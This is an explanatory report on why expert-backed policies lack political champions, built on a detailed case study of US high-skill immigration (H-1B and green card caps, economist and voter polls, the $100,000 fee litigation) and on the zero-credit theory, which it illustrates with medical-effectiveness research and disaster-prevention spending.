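# Why policies that experts support can lack political champions: high-skill immigration and AI safety measures

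## What it means for a policy to have expert support but no champion

High-skill immigration is the admission of foreign workers whom a country selects for advanced education, skills or achievement. The Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether letting employers hire many more immigrants with advanced science or engineering degrees would raise US income per person over time. Weighted by confidence, 94% of respondents agreed and none disagreed. In a 2024 Economic Innovation Group poll, about three quarters of US voters wanted more high-skill immigration. Yet bills in Congress to admit more of these workers keep failing to become law, and party leaders mostly focus on other issues.

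The economist Robert Frank gives highway congestion as another example. Drivers crowd the roads because the roads are mostly free, and a modest electronic toll would cut delays and raise money, part of which could compensate poorer drivers. Such proposals often attract little political support. *Why Government Fails to Adopt Painless Solutions to the Nation’s Problems*, a 2012 post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, gives one reason, from the political scientists Alan Gerber and Eric Patashnik. A policy whose benefits to society exceed its costs may still bring a politician more political costs than benefits, and then, in their words, it "may not find a political sponsor".

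### A definition and a test

An orphan policy is one with broad expert support that neither major political coalition prioritizes and spends political capital on. A champion is a politician or party leadership that spends time or bargaining power, or takes electoral risks, to pass a policy.

The word "spends" matters in both definitions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), members of Congress who introduce a bill often ask colleagues to cosponsor it to show that the idea has a solid base of support. Cosponsoring requires very little of a member. A bill could have a hundred cosponsors from both parties and still have no champion if none of them would give up anything else to see it pass.

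Three questions decide whether a policy counts as an orphan:

1. Is there documented expert agreement on a specific measure? Agreement is documented when someone has put a stated question to the relevant specialists and published the share who agreed.
2. Does either party's leadership treat the measure as a priority?
3. Does the measure stall for lack of a sponsor, and not because it lost an open fight?

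For an orphan policy the answers are yes, no and yes.

The requirement of a specific measure is strict, because agreement on a direction is weaker evidence of support than agreement on a bill. The economists' question referred to "many more immigrants" without specifying a number, a visa category or whether other immigrants would lose their places, all of which a bill has to settle. Public support also varies with the details. Stanford Public Pulse's *Visas for Immigrant Workers* (2026), a review of recent surveys, includes one in which 78% of adults favored admitting more high-skilled immigrants and another in which 59% of registered voters favored more H-1B visas, the main US temporary visa for workers in specialty occupations. The two surveys sampled different populations in different years, so the gap is only suggestive.

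The best evidence that a policy is a priority is that leaders use limited time or bargaining power on it. For example, a committee chair schedules a vote on it, a majority leader gives it several days of the Senate's time, or a negotiator refuses to sign a larger deal that leaves it out. Speeches and platform language are much weaker evidence.

The hard part is telling whether a policy lacks a champion or has one who lost. The voter identification bill that President Trump wanted the Senate to pass in the summer of 2026 clearly has a champion, whatever happens to it. Trump pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the chamber's 60-vote rule to get it through, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026).

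Most cases are less clear, because the lack of a recorded defeat proves little. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees rarely vote on a bill unless they expect a majority to support it, so opponents can block a bill without a recorded vote. High-skill immigration is a borderline case. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors more of it, wrote in 2022 that Republican leaders endorse skilled immigration while key Republican members block any bill that would raise the total number of immigrants. Those members are effective opponents, but there is still a case for calling the policy an orphan, because a champion would work to overcome a few determined members, and party leaders have seldom chosen to do so. A reader who finds that too generous could treat the third answer as "partly".

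### Two meanings of "orphaned"

People who write about neglected policies say a policy lacks a champion in two situations. In the first, a usable proposal exists and organised groups promote it, but no politician with power will use their time or influence to advance it. In the second, nobody has turned the idea into a draft bill, worked out which agency would run it, and taken it to a legislator.

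The second usage is common in writing on AI safety. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the overview of a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong, points to a shortage of advocates as the cause. The series estimates that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate and argues that ideas without dedicated advocates have almost no chance against opposition and inertia. One of its posts is about AI policies that lack such advocates. The ratio is the writer's own estimate, and the series calls for moving money and staff from research into advocacy, so it is better evidence of how some insiders see the problem than of how large the problem is.

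A proposal that lacks a draft needs a different remedy from one that lacks a champion. Drafting takes a few competent people and some months. Congress employs nonpartisan attorneys who help members put ideas into legislative language, so the main work is deciding who should do what, under which authority and with what budget. More drafting will not help a proposal that already has a text and a lobby. High-skill immigration reform lacks only a political champion. Think tanks have promoted it for years, and in February 2022 the House passed an exemption from the green card caps (the yearly limits on permanent residence) for immigrants with advanced degrees in science and technology. The exemption was then left out of the compromise that became law. Some AI proposals have neither a draft nor a champion. The missing draft may be why they have no champion, since a politician cannot easily fight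 for a bill that does not exist.

"Orphan policy" on its own always refers to the political sense.

### How Congress decides what gets a vote

A bill must become law before the two-year Congress ends, or a member must reintroduce it in a later one. It normally goes first to a committee. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses which bills get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, so many bills fail because the chair never takes them up.

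In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders largely control whether and how a bill reaches a floor vote. They can schedule it under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote, or send it through the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate and on which the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats. A bill that takes the second route needs only a simple majority on the floor. Members who want a vote that their leaders oppose have few ways to get one.

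The Senate is slower than the House because, on most questions, no rule lets a simple majority end debate. A minority can therefore block a bill by refusing to let debate end, a tactic called the filibuster. To end debate through a procedure called cloture, sixteen senators must sign a motion, and two session days later three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, must vote for it. Up to 30 hours of further consideration follow. Supporters may have to do this twice, once to bring the bill up and again to finish it. Unanimous consent would avoid the delay, but any senator can prevent it by objecting. Even a bill with 60 certain votes can therefore use up a week or more of floor time, which the majority leader has to take from other business.

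NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. They will run the committees and the floor from January 3, 2027. Their 56 Senate seats will be enough to confirm nominees and pass budget measures, but most other legislation will still need at least four Republican votes, according to Greene's (2026) *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*. Fifty-one senators could change the filibuster. However, Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) reports that at least four members of the Democratic caucus publicly oppose abolishing it, and that the party can lose only five votes. Even without the filibuster, President Trump could veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Democrats will be 11 votes short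 of that in the Senate.

Under these rules, popularity is not enough to pass a bill, because passing almost anything takes a lot of time and bargaining, and somebody has to be willing to do that work. But the rules apply to nearly every ordinary bill, so they cannot explain why some popular policies pass and others do not.

A proposal can avoid needing its own time on the floor if it is attached to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is under strong pressure to enact, such as the annual defense authorization. Senate amendments usually need not concern the same subject as the bill. The House is stricter, but its majority can waive the restriction. The Institute for Progress named the defense authorization and homeland security spending bills as possible vehicles for high-skill immigration. It also named reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain measures by simple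 majority. An attached proposal still needs someone to defend it when the two chambers settle the final text, because negotiators looking for things to drop will start with those that nobody is defending.

Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law on the same matter. It is a recurring issue in AI policy, where states have passed their own laws. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were seeking language to block enforcement of those laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would write existing federal AI programs into statute and allow preemption of state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A preemption clause makes it harder to count a bill's supporters, because a legislator can want the federal rule but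 refuse to give up the state one.

Presidents and agencies can also act without Congress, but only within limits set by statutes and the Constitution. Congress capped H-1B visas at 85,000 a year, but President Trump announced a $100,000 fee on new applications in September 2025, as 710 KNUS's *Poll* recounts. The immigration agency, not Congress, created the lottery that distributed the visas. The executive branch also has wide discretion over who qualifies for the O-1, an uncapped visa for people of extraordinary ability, but it cannot lift the caps on employment-based green cards, which the Institute for Progress regards as the main bottleneck.

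Executive action is quicker than a statute but easier to undo. A later president can reverse it, and courts can strike it down. The first Trump administration, for example, tried to replace the H-1B lottery and lost in court on procedural grounds. The scope of executive power is also often disputed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase such laws.

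### Expert support is not proof

Although "orphan" is a sympathetic word, calling a policy one should not suggest that it deserves a champion, because expert support does not show that a policy is right.

Experts' agreement is mostly about a policy's effects, but whether to adopt it also depends on who loses and how much those losses matter. Most of the economists who expected higher income per person also expected the pay premium of American workers with similar degrees to fall, at least temporarily. Oliver Hart of Harvard thought the country would gain overall but warned that "there may be losers as well as winners". Someone can accept these predictions and still oppose the policy on behalf of the losers. Frank's congestion toll has the same difficulty. It leaves everyone better off only if the government actually pays the compensation, so a legislator who doubts that it will has a sound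 reason to vote no.

Experts can also be overconfident or have a stake in the answer. When the Kent A. Clark Center asked a related question, whether the average citizen would be better off with more highly educated immigrants, Caroline Hoxby of Stanford replied that the economics has no simple answer and involves trade-offs. In the income poll, José Scheinkman of Columbia disclosed that he had benefited from a policy letting universities hire foreign faculty. These responses don't overturn the panel's view, but they do mean that a legislator who ignores an expert consensus is not necessarily ignorant or captured.

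Such policies may stall for any of four reasons, and more than one can apply to the same policy. Politicians may get so little credit for solving the problem that none of them finds the effort worthwhile. Opponents may care more than supporters and organise better, so that a minority outweighs a majority. Each party may want a version of the policy that the other rejects, so the general idea has broad support but no actual bill has a majority. Or the experts may agree on less than it seems, accepting the same broad claim but disagreeing about the specific terms of a policy.

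## High-skill immigration: what experts agree on and where the policy stands

Most skilled foreign workers who settle in the United States first get a temporary visa tied to a job, usually an H-1B, and later a green card. Congress limits both, and the limit on green cards causes most of the waiting.

### How the visa system works

An employer petitions for an H-1B visa on behalf of a particular worker, for a job that normally requires at least a bachelor's degree. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for workers with advanced degrees. Each lasts three to six years, according to Raymond's (2026) *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Renewals and hires by universities and nonprofit research institutions do not count against the cap, so the government could approve about 400,000 H-1B petitions in 2024, a Pew Research Center figure cited in Fox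 Business' *Business leaders warn Trump's $100K H-1B visa fee could hurt innovation*. People born in India made up 73% of visa holders and people born in China 12%.

Employers want far more H-1B visas than the cap allows. In 2022 they filed nearly 500,000 petitions for 85,000 places, so roughly one in six could succeed. The immigration agency chose among them by lottery, which gave a world-class researcher about the same chance as an entry-level programmer. Advocates of more skilled immigration disliked this too. For example, Economic Innovation Group's reform plan, *Exceptional by Design* (2025), criticizes the program for failing to pick the highest earners. The Trump administration has since changed the lottery but not the number of visas. CSIS's *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests* discusses this change among several reforms. Since the 2026 draw, a job at the top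 of a four-step wage scale gets four entries and a job at the bottom gets one.

The green card limits are older and tighter. In 1990, Congress set the number of employment-based green cards at about 140,000 a year, and many of those go to workers' spouses and children. People born in any one country, whatever its population, can receive no more than about 7% of the total, or roughly 9,800 a year, unless cards would otherwise go unused. Since nearly three quarters of H-1B holders were born in India, Indian workers can wait decades in some categories.

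The law lets people in the green card queue keep working by renewing their H-1B visas past the usual six years. Changing jobs or starting a company puts their place in the queue at risk, and the Institute for Progress argues that many stay at "safe" employers as a result. Raising the H-1B cap without adding green cards would therefore mostly make the queue longer.

Two other routes have no cap. The O-1, for people with extraordinary ability, gives holders more freedom to change jobs or found a company. The J-1 is for exchange visitors, including many researchers and doctors in training. Many J-1 holders must go home for two years afterward unless they get a waiver, which a federal agency interested in their work can request. The Institute for Progress proposed in 2022 that agencies such as the National Science Foundation or the Defense Department publish standard criteria for these waivers.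 An administration could do that without Congress, but anyone who wanted to stay permanently would still need a green card.

### What economists have agreed to

The Kent A. Clark Center has polled its panel of economists on skilled immigration several times. In a poll about ten years ago, with responses weighted by confidence, 94% expected higher income per person. On a companion question, 80% expected at least a temporary fall in the pay premium of Americans with advanced science or engineering degrees, 16% were uncertain and 4% disagreed. Richard Thaler of the University of Chicago joked that the question was for "weeding out respondents who are asleep". Kenneth Judd of Stanford thought the effect would be tiny at any politically feasible level of immigration.

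In February 2013, the center asked whether more highly educated immigrants would benefit the average citizen, and the economics blog Econlib (2013) described the result as "very lop-sided agreement". Some panelists expressed doubts in their written comments. Christopher Udry of Northwestern called the overall benefits enormous but said economists understood their distribution less well. Robert Hall of Stanford thought almost any worker was a benefit, but that family members might be costly.

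In a third poll, the Kent A. Clark Center asked whether significantly fewer H-1B visas would materially raise tax revenue, or employment for American workers, over the next four years. Nearly all the economists who left comments doubted it. Robert Shimer of Chicago expected some of the jobs to go to native-born workers and many others to move abroad. David Autor of MIT thought H-1B workers might slightly depress the wages of high-skill workers without reducing the total number of jobs.

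This last poll is weaker support for the program than it looks. The word "materially" sets a high bar, and Oliver Hart pointed out that there are not many H-1B visas, so an economist could reject both statements just because the program is small. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago called the H-1B a flawed way to admit skilled workers because it gives employers control over workers' immigration status, though he opposed scrapping it without a replacement.

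In another Clark Center poll of the panel, 93% agreed that tighter visa restrictions on skilled workers would deter top foreign students from applying to US universities, and nobody disagreed.

### What the studies measured

Skilled immigrants tend to go to firms and cities that are already growing, so a simple comparison would overstate how much growth they cause. The H-1B lottery helps researchers avoid this problem because it randomly selects which applicants get workers. Conversable Economist (2025), economist Timothy Taylor's blog, describes one such study, which the economist Michael Clemens had summarized. Firms that won the lottery went on to produce 27% more than firms that lost, and they employed no fewer US-born workers.

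Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared firms that won and lost earlier lotteries and got less favorable results. They found that the winners had no significant increase in patents and that the additional H-1B workers substantially displaced the firms' other employees. Even with a good research design, economists disagree about whether these workers add to a firm's staff or partly replace it.

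Lottery studies also compare firms rather than whole economies, a limitation that a larger sample cannot fix. They would exaggerate the benefit of visas if winning firms grew by taking business from losing ones. They may also miss the loss to the country if losing firms move work abroad. In The Regulatory Review's *Competing Visions of H-1B Reform* (2026), Philip Luck and Thibault Denamiel of CSIS cite research showing that firms denied H-1B visas are more likely to hire abroad.

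Taylor also describes a study of cities which found that when foreign science and technology workers' share of a city's employment rose by one percentage point, wages rose by 7–8% for US-born college graduates and 3–4% for other US-born workers. These effects are very large, though one percentage point of a city's whole workforce is also a very large inflow. The researchers had to assume that cities with established foreign communities would not have grown faster anyway, which is open to reasonable doubt.

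A third approach is to simulate the economy without the immigrants. Bound, Khanna and Morales (2017), in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.*, did this with data from 1994 to 2001 and allowed for immigrants' contribution to innovation. They concluded that immigration made Americans better off overall, but estimated that without it, US computer scientists in 2001 would have earned 2.6–5.1% more and 6.1–10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. Khanna told Quartz that the team had not known in advance whether innovation or competition would matter more for these workers, and competition turned out to matter much more.

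The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) describes a related study covering 1995 to 2010, which estimated a 1.5% loss in wages and a 9% loss in employment among US computer scientists. Most of the employment loss came from students choosing other subjects, not from layoffs. This harm is milder than losing a job, but voters and legislators can hardly see it, and the people affected may never know about it.

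| Method | Overall result | Result for US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery study in Conversable Economist | Winning firms produce 27% more | No fewer US-born employees |
| Doran, Gelber and Isen's lottery study | No significant rise in patents | Substantial displacement within the firm |
| City comparison | Higher wages across the city | Graduates gain 7–8%, others 3–4%, per percentage point of foreign technology workers |
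| Bound and colleagues' model | Americans gain overall | Computer scientists lose wages and jobs |

The city study and the model differ on who gains most. In the city study, college graduates gained about twice as much as everyone else, so the gap between them widened. In the model, as Quartz reports it, college graduates generally lost from the H-1B program while other workers gained from cheaper technology. Advocates often say that skilled immigration reduces inequality, a claim also made in *High-skilled Immigration* (2025), an Economic Innovation Group podcast with the think tank's economists. That claim fits the model's results but contradicts the city study's.

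Advocates have a stronger case on the budget. Connor O'Brien, one of the podcast's guests, said that the average H-1B worker earns about $130,000 a year and pays $40,000 more in federal taxes than they use in federal services. The group estimates that half a million more skilled workers a year would save taxpayers $1.1 trillion over ten years. That total depends heavily on whether the additional workers would earn as much as the current ones. But even Steven Camarota of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, told InsideSources that highly educated immigrants generally pay more in taxes than they use in services.

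The Institute for Progress notes that immigrants are 14% of the population but account for 30% of patents, and it cites an estimate that credits skilled immigration with nearly three quarters of US innovation since 1976. A research review cited by the Clark Center puts the immigrant share of invention and entrepreneurship at about a quarter. All these figures describe the contributions of past immigrants, including some extraordinary people, so they provide little evidence of what the next 10,000 H-1B workers would add.

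The evidence that the country gains from high-skill immigration is strong and comes from several methods with different weaknesses. The evidence is much more mixed on which Americans gain and how well the H-1B program selects people.

### What voters think

The most detailed poll, by Echelon Insights for the Economic Innovation Group, surveyed 2,036 registered voters in April 2024, plus extra respondents in swing states. It found that 74% favored "allowing more legal, high-skilled immigration to the United States" and 18% opposed it. When interviewers supplied a short definition, support rose to 78%. Support was 86% among people planning to vote for Joe Biden and 71% among those planning to vote for Donald Trump.

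The group wants more skilled immigration, so a second source is useful. AEI's *More High-Skill Immigration Is Popular. Let's Act on That* (2024) reports a September 2024 Pew poll in which 71% of Trump supporters and 87% of Harris supporters favored admitting more high-skilled immigrants. Pew's results are almost identical to the first pollster's.

Voter support for high-skill immigration is broad but fairly shallow. In Economic Innovation Group's *EIG Skilled Immigration Survey Topline* (2024), only 35% of voters called improving the legal immigration system to prioritize highly skilled workers a top priority for Congress, compared with 55% for securing the border and 77% for reducing inflation. Many supporters also don't expect to benefit themselves. In the same survey, 70% thought high-skill immigration was good for the national economy, but 44% thought it was good for them personally.

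The pollsters also asked voters to choose between two hypothetical candidates who both supported border security but disagreed about high-skill immigration. The candidate who supported high-skill immigration won by 49% to 46%. The Economic Innovation Group reads this as evidence that the position carries little risk, since even opponents of high-skill immigration narrowly preferred that candidate. But a politician could reasonably find the result less encouraging, because a policy that voters favored by 56 points gave the candidate who backed it a lead of only three points.

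Public opinion has changed little since then. Stanford Public Pulse found no meaningful change in support for work-based immigration between 2023 and 2025, and 70% of registered voters supported the H-1B program in January 2025. Voters are more skeptical of the reasons employers give for using it. A Napolitan News (2025) poll in October found that 71% rejected the idea that Americans are unwilling to do computer-related jobs, and that opinion was split on why companies use the visa.

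### From the Republican split to the $100,000 fee

Republicans had their first open argument about high-skill immigration in December 2024, just after Trump won the election. Technology executives who had joined his coalition, including Elon Musk, defended the H-1B visa, while populists such as Steve Bannon attacked it. Adam Ozimek, the Economic Innovation Group's chief economist, said the party had kept the disagreement in the background to get through the election. Trump seemed to side with the executives. O'Brien noted that Trump had long talked about being open to top talent, and separated "the man from the movement".

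On September 19, 2025, Trump sided with the populists on the H-1B by signing a proclamation that required a $100,000 payment for new visas. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000. Trump said they had exploited the program to replace American workers with lower-paid, less skilled ones.

The fee mainly affects employers who recruit from abroad, and by July 2026 few of them had paid it. It does not apply to renewals, or to foreign citizens already in the country on student visas, who generally make up a large share of new H-1B workers. According to the Regulatory Review, Clemens considers a visa tax of this kind less efficient than setting a wage floor or giving workers more freedom to change employers.

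The legal dispute is about whether a president can impose such a charge. *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee rule* (Peak and O'Brien, 2025) explains that the proclamation is formally a ban on entry that employers can lift by paying. The form matters because a statute lets presidents suspend the entry of foreigners, but only Congress can levy a tax.

In December 2025, a federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in a suit by the US Chamber of Commerce. The administration then lost in Massachusetts, where Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for the 20 states that had sued, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. His June 8, 2026 decision struck down the fee as a tax that Congress had never authorized. On July 24, the appeals court in Boston refused to suspend that ruling while the government appealed.

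Trump extended the fee anyway on September 18, 2026. Twelve days later, a federal judge in California ruled against it in a third case. *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, describes the order as a partial preliminary injunction. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*, the judge set aside the agencies' policies for implementing the fee because the agencies had skipped required rulemaking steps. In late October, the Massachusetts order still blocked the fee nationwide, and appeals were pending in all three cases. The California court will hear the government's request to pause proceedings there on January 14, 2027.

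Employers, workers and states fought the fee mostly in court, and members of Congress mostly commented on the results. Tucson Post's *US lawmakers cheer as court blocks USD 100,000 H-1B fee* reports that several members from both parties welcomed the June ruling. They tended to talk about local shortages. Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, said rural school districts relied on the visa to hire teachers. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, promoted his bipartisan bill to exempt health care workers from the fee. Both were defending particular employers' access to the existing program, which is much easier to argue for than admitting more people.

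### Critics in both parties

Other members of Congress want to tighten the program or end it. In September 2025 Senators Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, reintroduced a bill to strengthen protections for American workers and increase federal oversight. The independent Bernie Sanders and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal cosponsored it. In February 2026 Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill to abolish the visa.

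Grassley and Durbin first introduced their H-1B bill in 2007. Both have been senior members of the committee that handles immigration, but the bill still hasn't become law. Tightening the H-1B by statute seems almost as hard as expanding it. Trump got further because he acted without Congress, but the courts have blocked the fee.

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but the new Congress may not be friendlier to the H-1B visa program. *H-1B visa program faces an uphill battle in the next Congress* (Mullick, 2026) lists several Democratic critics. Scott Colom, who won a Republican-held Senate seat in Mississippi, questioned at his first town hall after the election why technology companies recruit abroad when they could train Americans. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants more oversight of companies that hire H-1B workers while laying off Americans. Sherrod Brown, who is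 returning to the Senate from Ohio, has close ties to organized labor. Mullick argues that fear of AI replacing white-collar workers will make the program harder to defend, since employers have long justified it by citing a shortage of skilled professionals.

But these critics don't all want the same thing, and few of the Democrats among them want to end the program. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, wants rules that stop companies from displacing Americans or underpaying foreign workers. A legislator could support those rules and also want more skilled immigrants. Grassley may hold both views. In 2022 the Institute for Progress quoted him as saying he had "changed [his] mind completely" on skills-based immigration reform, and three years later he was again trying to tighten the H-1B rules.

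### Does the policy still lack a champion?

The current H-1B program is easy to confuse with the broader policy of admitting more high-skill immigrants, above all by raising the green card caps. The H-1B program has active opponents in both parties. It is no longer neglected, because the fight over it is open and a president has put significant political effort into restricting it. Most of its Democratic critics have not attacked the broader policy, but neither they nor their leaders have taken it up.

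Politicians have endorsed the broader idea for years with little political risk. Hillary Clinton proposed in 2016 to "staple" green cards to the degrees of science and technology graduates, and Chicago Booth noted at the time that Mitt Romney and Barack Obama had suggested similar policies. None of the three got such a policy through Congress, and the green card exemption that the House passed in 2022 never became law.

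So the broader policy still counts as an orphan, though less clearly than it did then. Opposition to the H-1B makes it riskier to sponsor any bill that helps foreign professionals, because an opponent can describe a green card bill as a gift to the same employers. That makes it harder to tell whether a stalled bill lacked a sponsor or would have lost anyway. The program's defenders in Congress are asking for very little. Lawler's bill would only restore for health care employers the terms that every employer had before September 2025.

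## First explanation: politicians get no credit for solving the problem

A politician who takes up a neglected policy immediately gives up time, bargaining power and sometimes popularity, and may get nothing in return. Gerber and Patashnik (2006), in *Government Performance*, used this to explain generally why good policies go without sponsors. They call it zero-credit policymaking when solving a problem would bring society large net benefits but bring no politician a worthwhile reward.

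### The sponsor's calculation

The argument starts from a deliberately crude model of democracy from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In this model, politicians want only to win office, and voters judge them and vote. Politicians therefore solve problems only as a by-product of competing for votes.

A politician with a good but unfamiliar idea must first persuade the public to want it, which is risky. Voters know that some promised solutions are bogus, so many will doubt the proposal and then the politician, and opponents will encourage the doubt. Gerber and Patashnik give the example of George W. Bush's attempt to privatize Social Security, which took time from his other priorities and seemed to lower his overall standing.

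A politician who persuades voters to support a policy can't patent the idea, as a company can patent a new product. A rival can wait until opinion has moved and then offer a similar plan, perhaps one that suits voters better. Once every candidate supports the policy, voters have no reason to prefer the one who first argued for it. Politicians who expect this have little reason to make the case.

One can write the argument as a condition. A politician will champion a policy only if:

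**chance of success × votes gained × share of credit > cost**

"Votes gained" means the votes a politician would gain from the policy if they got all the credit for it. The votes lost include those the politician could have won by spending the time on something else, and those they might lose by looking foolish. The numbers below are invented.

| Politician | Chance of success | Votes gained | Share of credit | Expected gain | Cost |
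|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes first, nobody copies | 0.3 | 40,000 | 1 | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| Goes first, rivals copy | 0.3 | 40,000 | 0.25 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Waits, then copies | 0.8 | 40,000 | 0.25 | 8,000 | 1,000 |

Being the first to champion a policy is worthwhile for a politician only if no other politician copies it. Waiting for someone else to go first is worthwhile even if it earns only a quarter of the credit, because by then the policy is more likely to pass and easier to support. So every politician prefers to wait, and nobody starts.

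The condition does not include the benefit to society, so a policy that saves the country $20 billion is no more attractive to a sponsor than one that saves $2 billion, unless voters can tell the difference.

### Research on which medical treatments work

Gerber and Patashnik developed the idea while studying American medicine, where doctors often adopt treatments before anyone has tested them properly. In a trial published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2002, patients who had a common operation for knee arthritis did no better than patients whose surgeons only pretended to operate. Patashnik told Good Authority, a political science site, that medical societies attacked the study and lobbied to keep Medicare paying for the operation. Surgeons eventually performed it less often, but they kept performing closely related procedures backed by weak evidence.

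More research comparing treatments would save money and spare patients useless operations. According to the essay *Problem Solving in a Polarized Age*, policy experts associated with both parties agree on the problem and the remedy. But a politician who takes up the cause has to tell voters that their doctors may be wrong, and voters trust doctors far more than politicians.

Congress had already seen a backlash against an agency it created in 1989 to develop guidelines for doctors. After the agency released a report favoring nonsurgical treatment for low-back pain, back surgeons protested, and Congress slashed the agency's budget and narrowed its authority.

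Congress tried again in 2010, when the Affordable Care Act created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which pays for studies comparing treatments. This time the obstacle was party conflict. Conservatives had long complained about wasteful medical spending and might have supported the institute, but it was part of Barack Obama's health law. A Republican congressional aide compared the struggle over that law to a knife fight, in which nobody stops to praise an opponent.

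In December 2019 Congress extended PCORI's funding through 2029, and by the end of 2024 PCORI had paid for 950 studies, according to *Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. PCORI has been much less successful at changing medical practice. *Comparatively Ineffective?* (Patashnik 2020) describes its struggle to influence what doctors do and what insurers pay for. GAO found that between 2016 and March 2025 the federal health department publicized the findings of 16 PCORI studies and helped put the findings of one into practice, though PCORI also has its own programs for this.

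This history fits the theory only partly. The institute did have a sponsor, and Congress has kept funding it. But politicians have avoided the part that would anger doctors, since PCORI is designed not to make policy recommendations. Because doctors are a well-organised lobby, we can't tell from this case whether politicians held back because they expected no reward or because they feared a powerful opponent.

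### Spending before and after a disaster

Natural disasters allow a cleaner test because the government spends money both to prevent damage and to repair it, so researchers can see which wins votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 US counties. They combined the results with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each election. They removed national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so that a county that always votes Republican or always floods would not distort the result.

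When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness spending prevented far more damage than it cost. A 1% increase, about $6.7 million over two election cycles, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.1%, or $49 million, a return of about $7 per dollar. The estimate rises to about $15 when it includes later years, after allowing for interest and the gradual wear of levees and equipment. These are average returns, and the next project would probably return less, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first. Despite these returns, the federal government was spending about $195 million a year on preparedness, compared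 with about $3 billion on relief.

Healy and Malhotra also tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness. Short memories did not seem to be the cause, since money spent in the year before an election had about the same effect as money spent earlier. Confusion over which president deserved the credit did not seem to be the cause either, since voters did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief payments made directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward that as well.

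Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters care only about disaster relief, not prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) disagree in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would prioritize prevention over relief, while 20% would prioritize relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. When respondents judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for disaster spending, spending on prevention improved their opinions of the governors 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did.

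Surveys about imaginary governors are weaker evidence than election results, and this one did not use a random sample. But Gilens and colleagues also found that voters approved 82% of the 11 state referendums devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022, versus 75% of comparable referendums on all subjects.

Both findings can be true. Survey respondents learned what each governor had spent, and referendum voters see the project on the ballot, but in an ordinary election hardly anyone knows what the federal government spent on the local levee. On this explanation, voters value prevention and would reward it if they knew about it. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

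Politicians might earn some credit for prevention by making it visible, whereas they could do little if voters did not want it. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities up to $1 million each for preparedness work that involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democratic vote held up 1.9% better in those counties in 2000. They call this result only suggestive because the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways they could not measure.

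### Whether voters notice effective legislators

Presidents get more attention than anyone else in American politics, so members of Congress should find it even harder to earn credit. Political scientists measure a member's effectiveness by how far the bills the member sponsors advance toward becoming law. Members who score well do no better in general elections than those who score badly, although voters approve of effective members when researchers point them out.

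In *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) studied at what point legislators fail to get credit for their work. They used software to identify tweets, Facebook posts and email newsletters from 2009 to 2022 in which members of Congress claimed credit for something. More effective members claimed credit more often, so the claims were, on the whole, informative. But members who claimed credit more often were not more popular with their constituents, except that those who made more claims about policy work were slightly more popular among independents and the other party's voters.

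The main problem with claiming credit is that few constituents see the message, not that they disbelieve it. Simas and colleagues estimate that between 1% and 5% of constituents follow their member online or subscribe to a newsletter. In 2021 and 2022, a typical Facebook post by a House member got about 890 views, and a post claiming credit for policy work got about 230, in districts of more than 700,000 people. In an experiment with 1,380 people, nearly 60% of those who saw a legislator claim credit thought he probably or definitely meant it.

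In an earlier draft of the same study, from January 2025, Simas and colleagues used six years of messages and treated the claims as mostly cheap talk. They changed their minds when they had more data, but both versions found little or no gain in approval.

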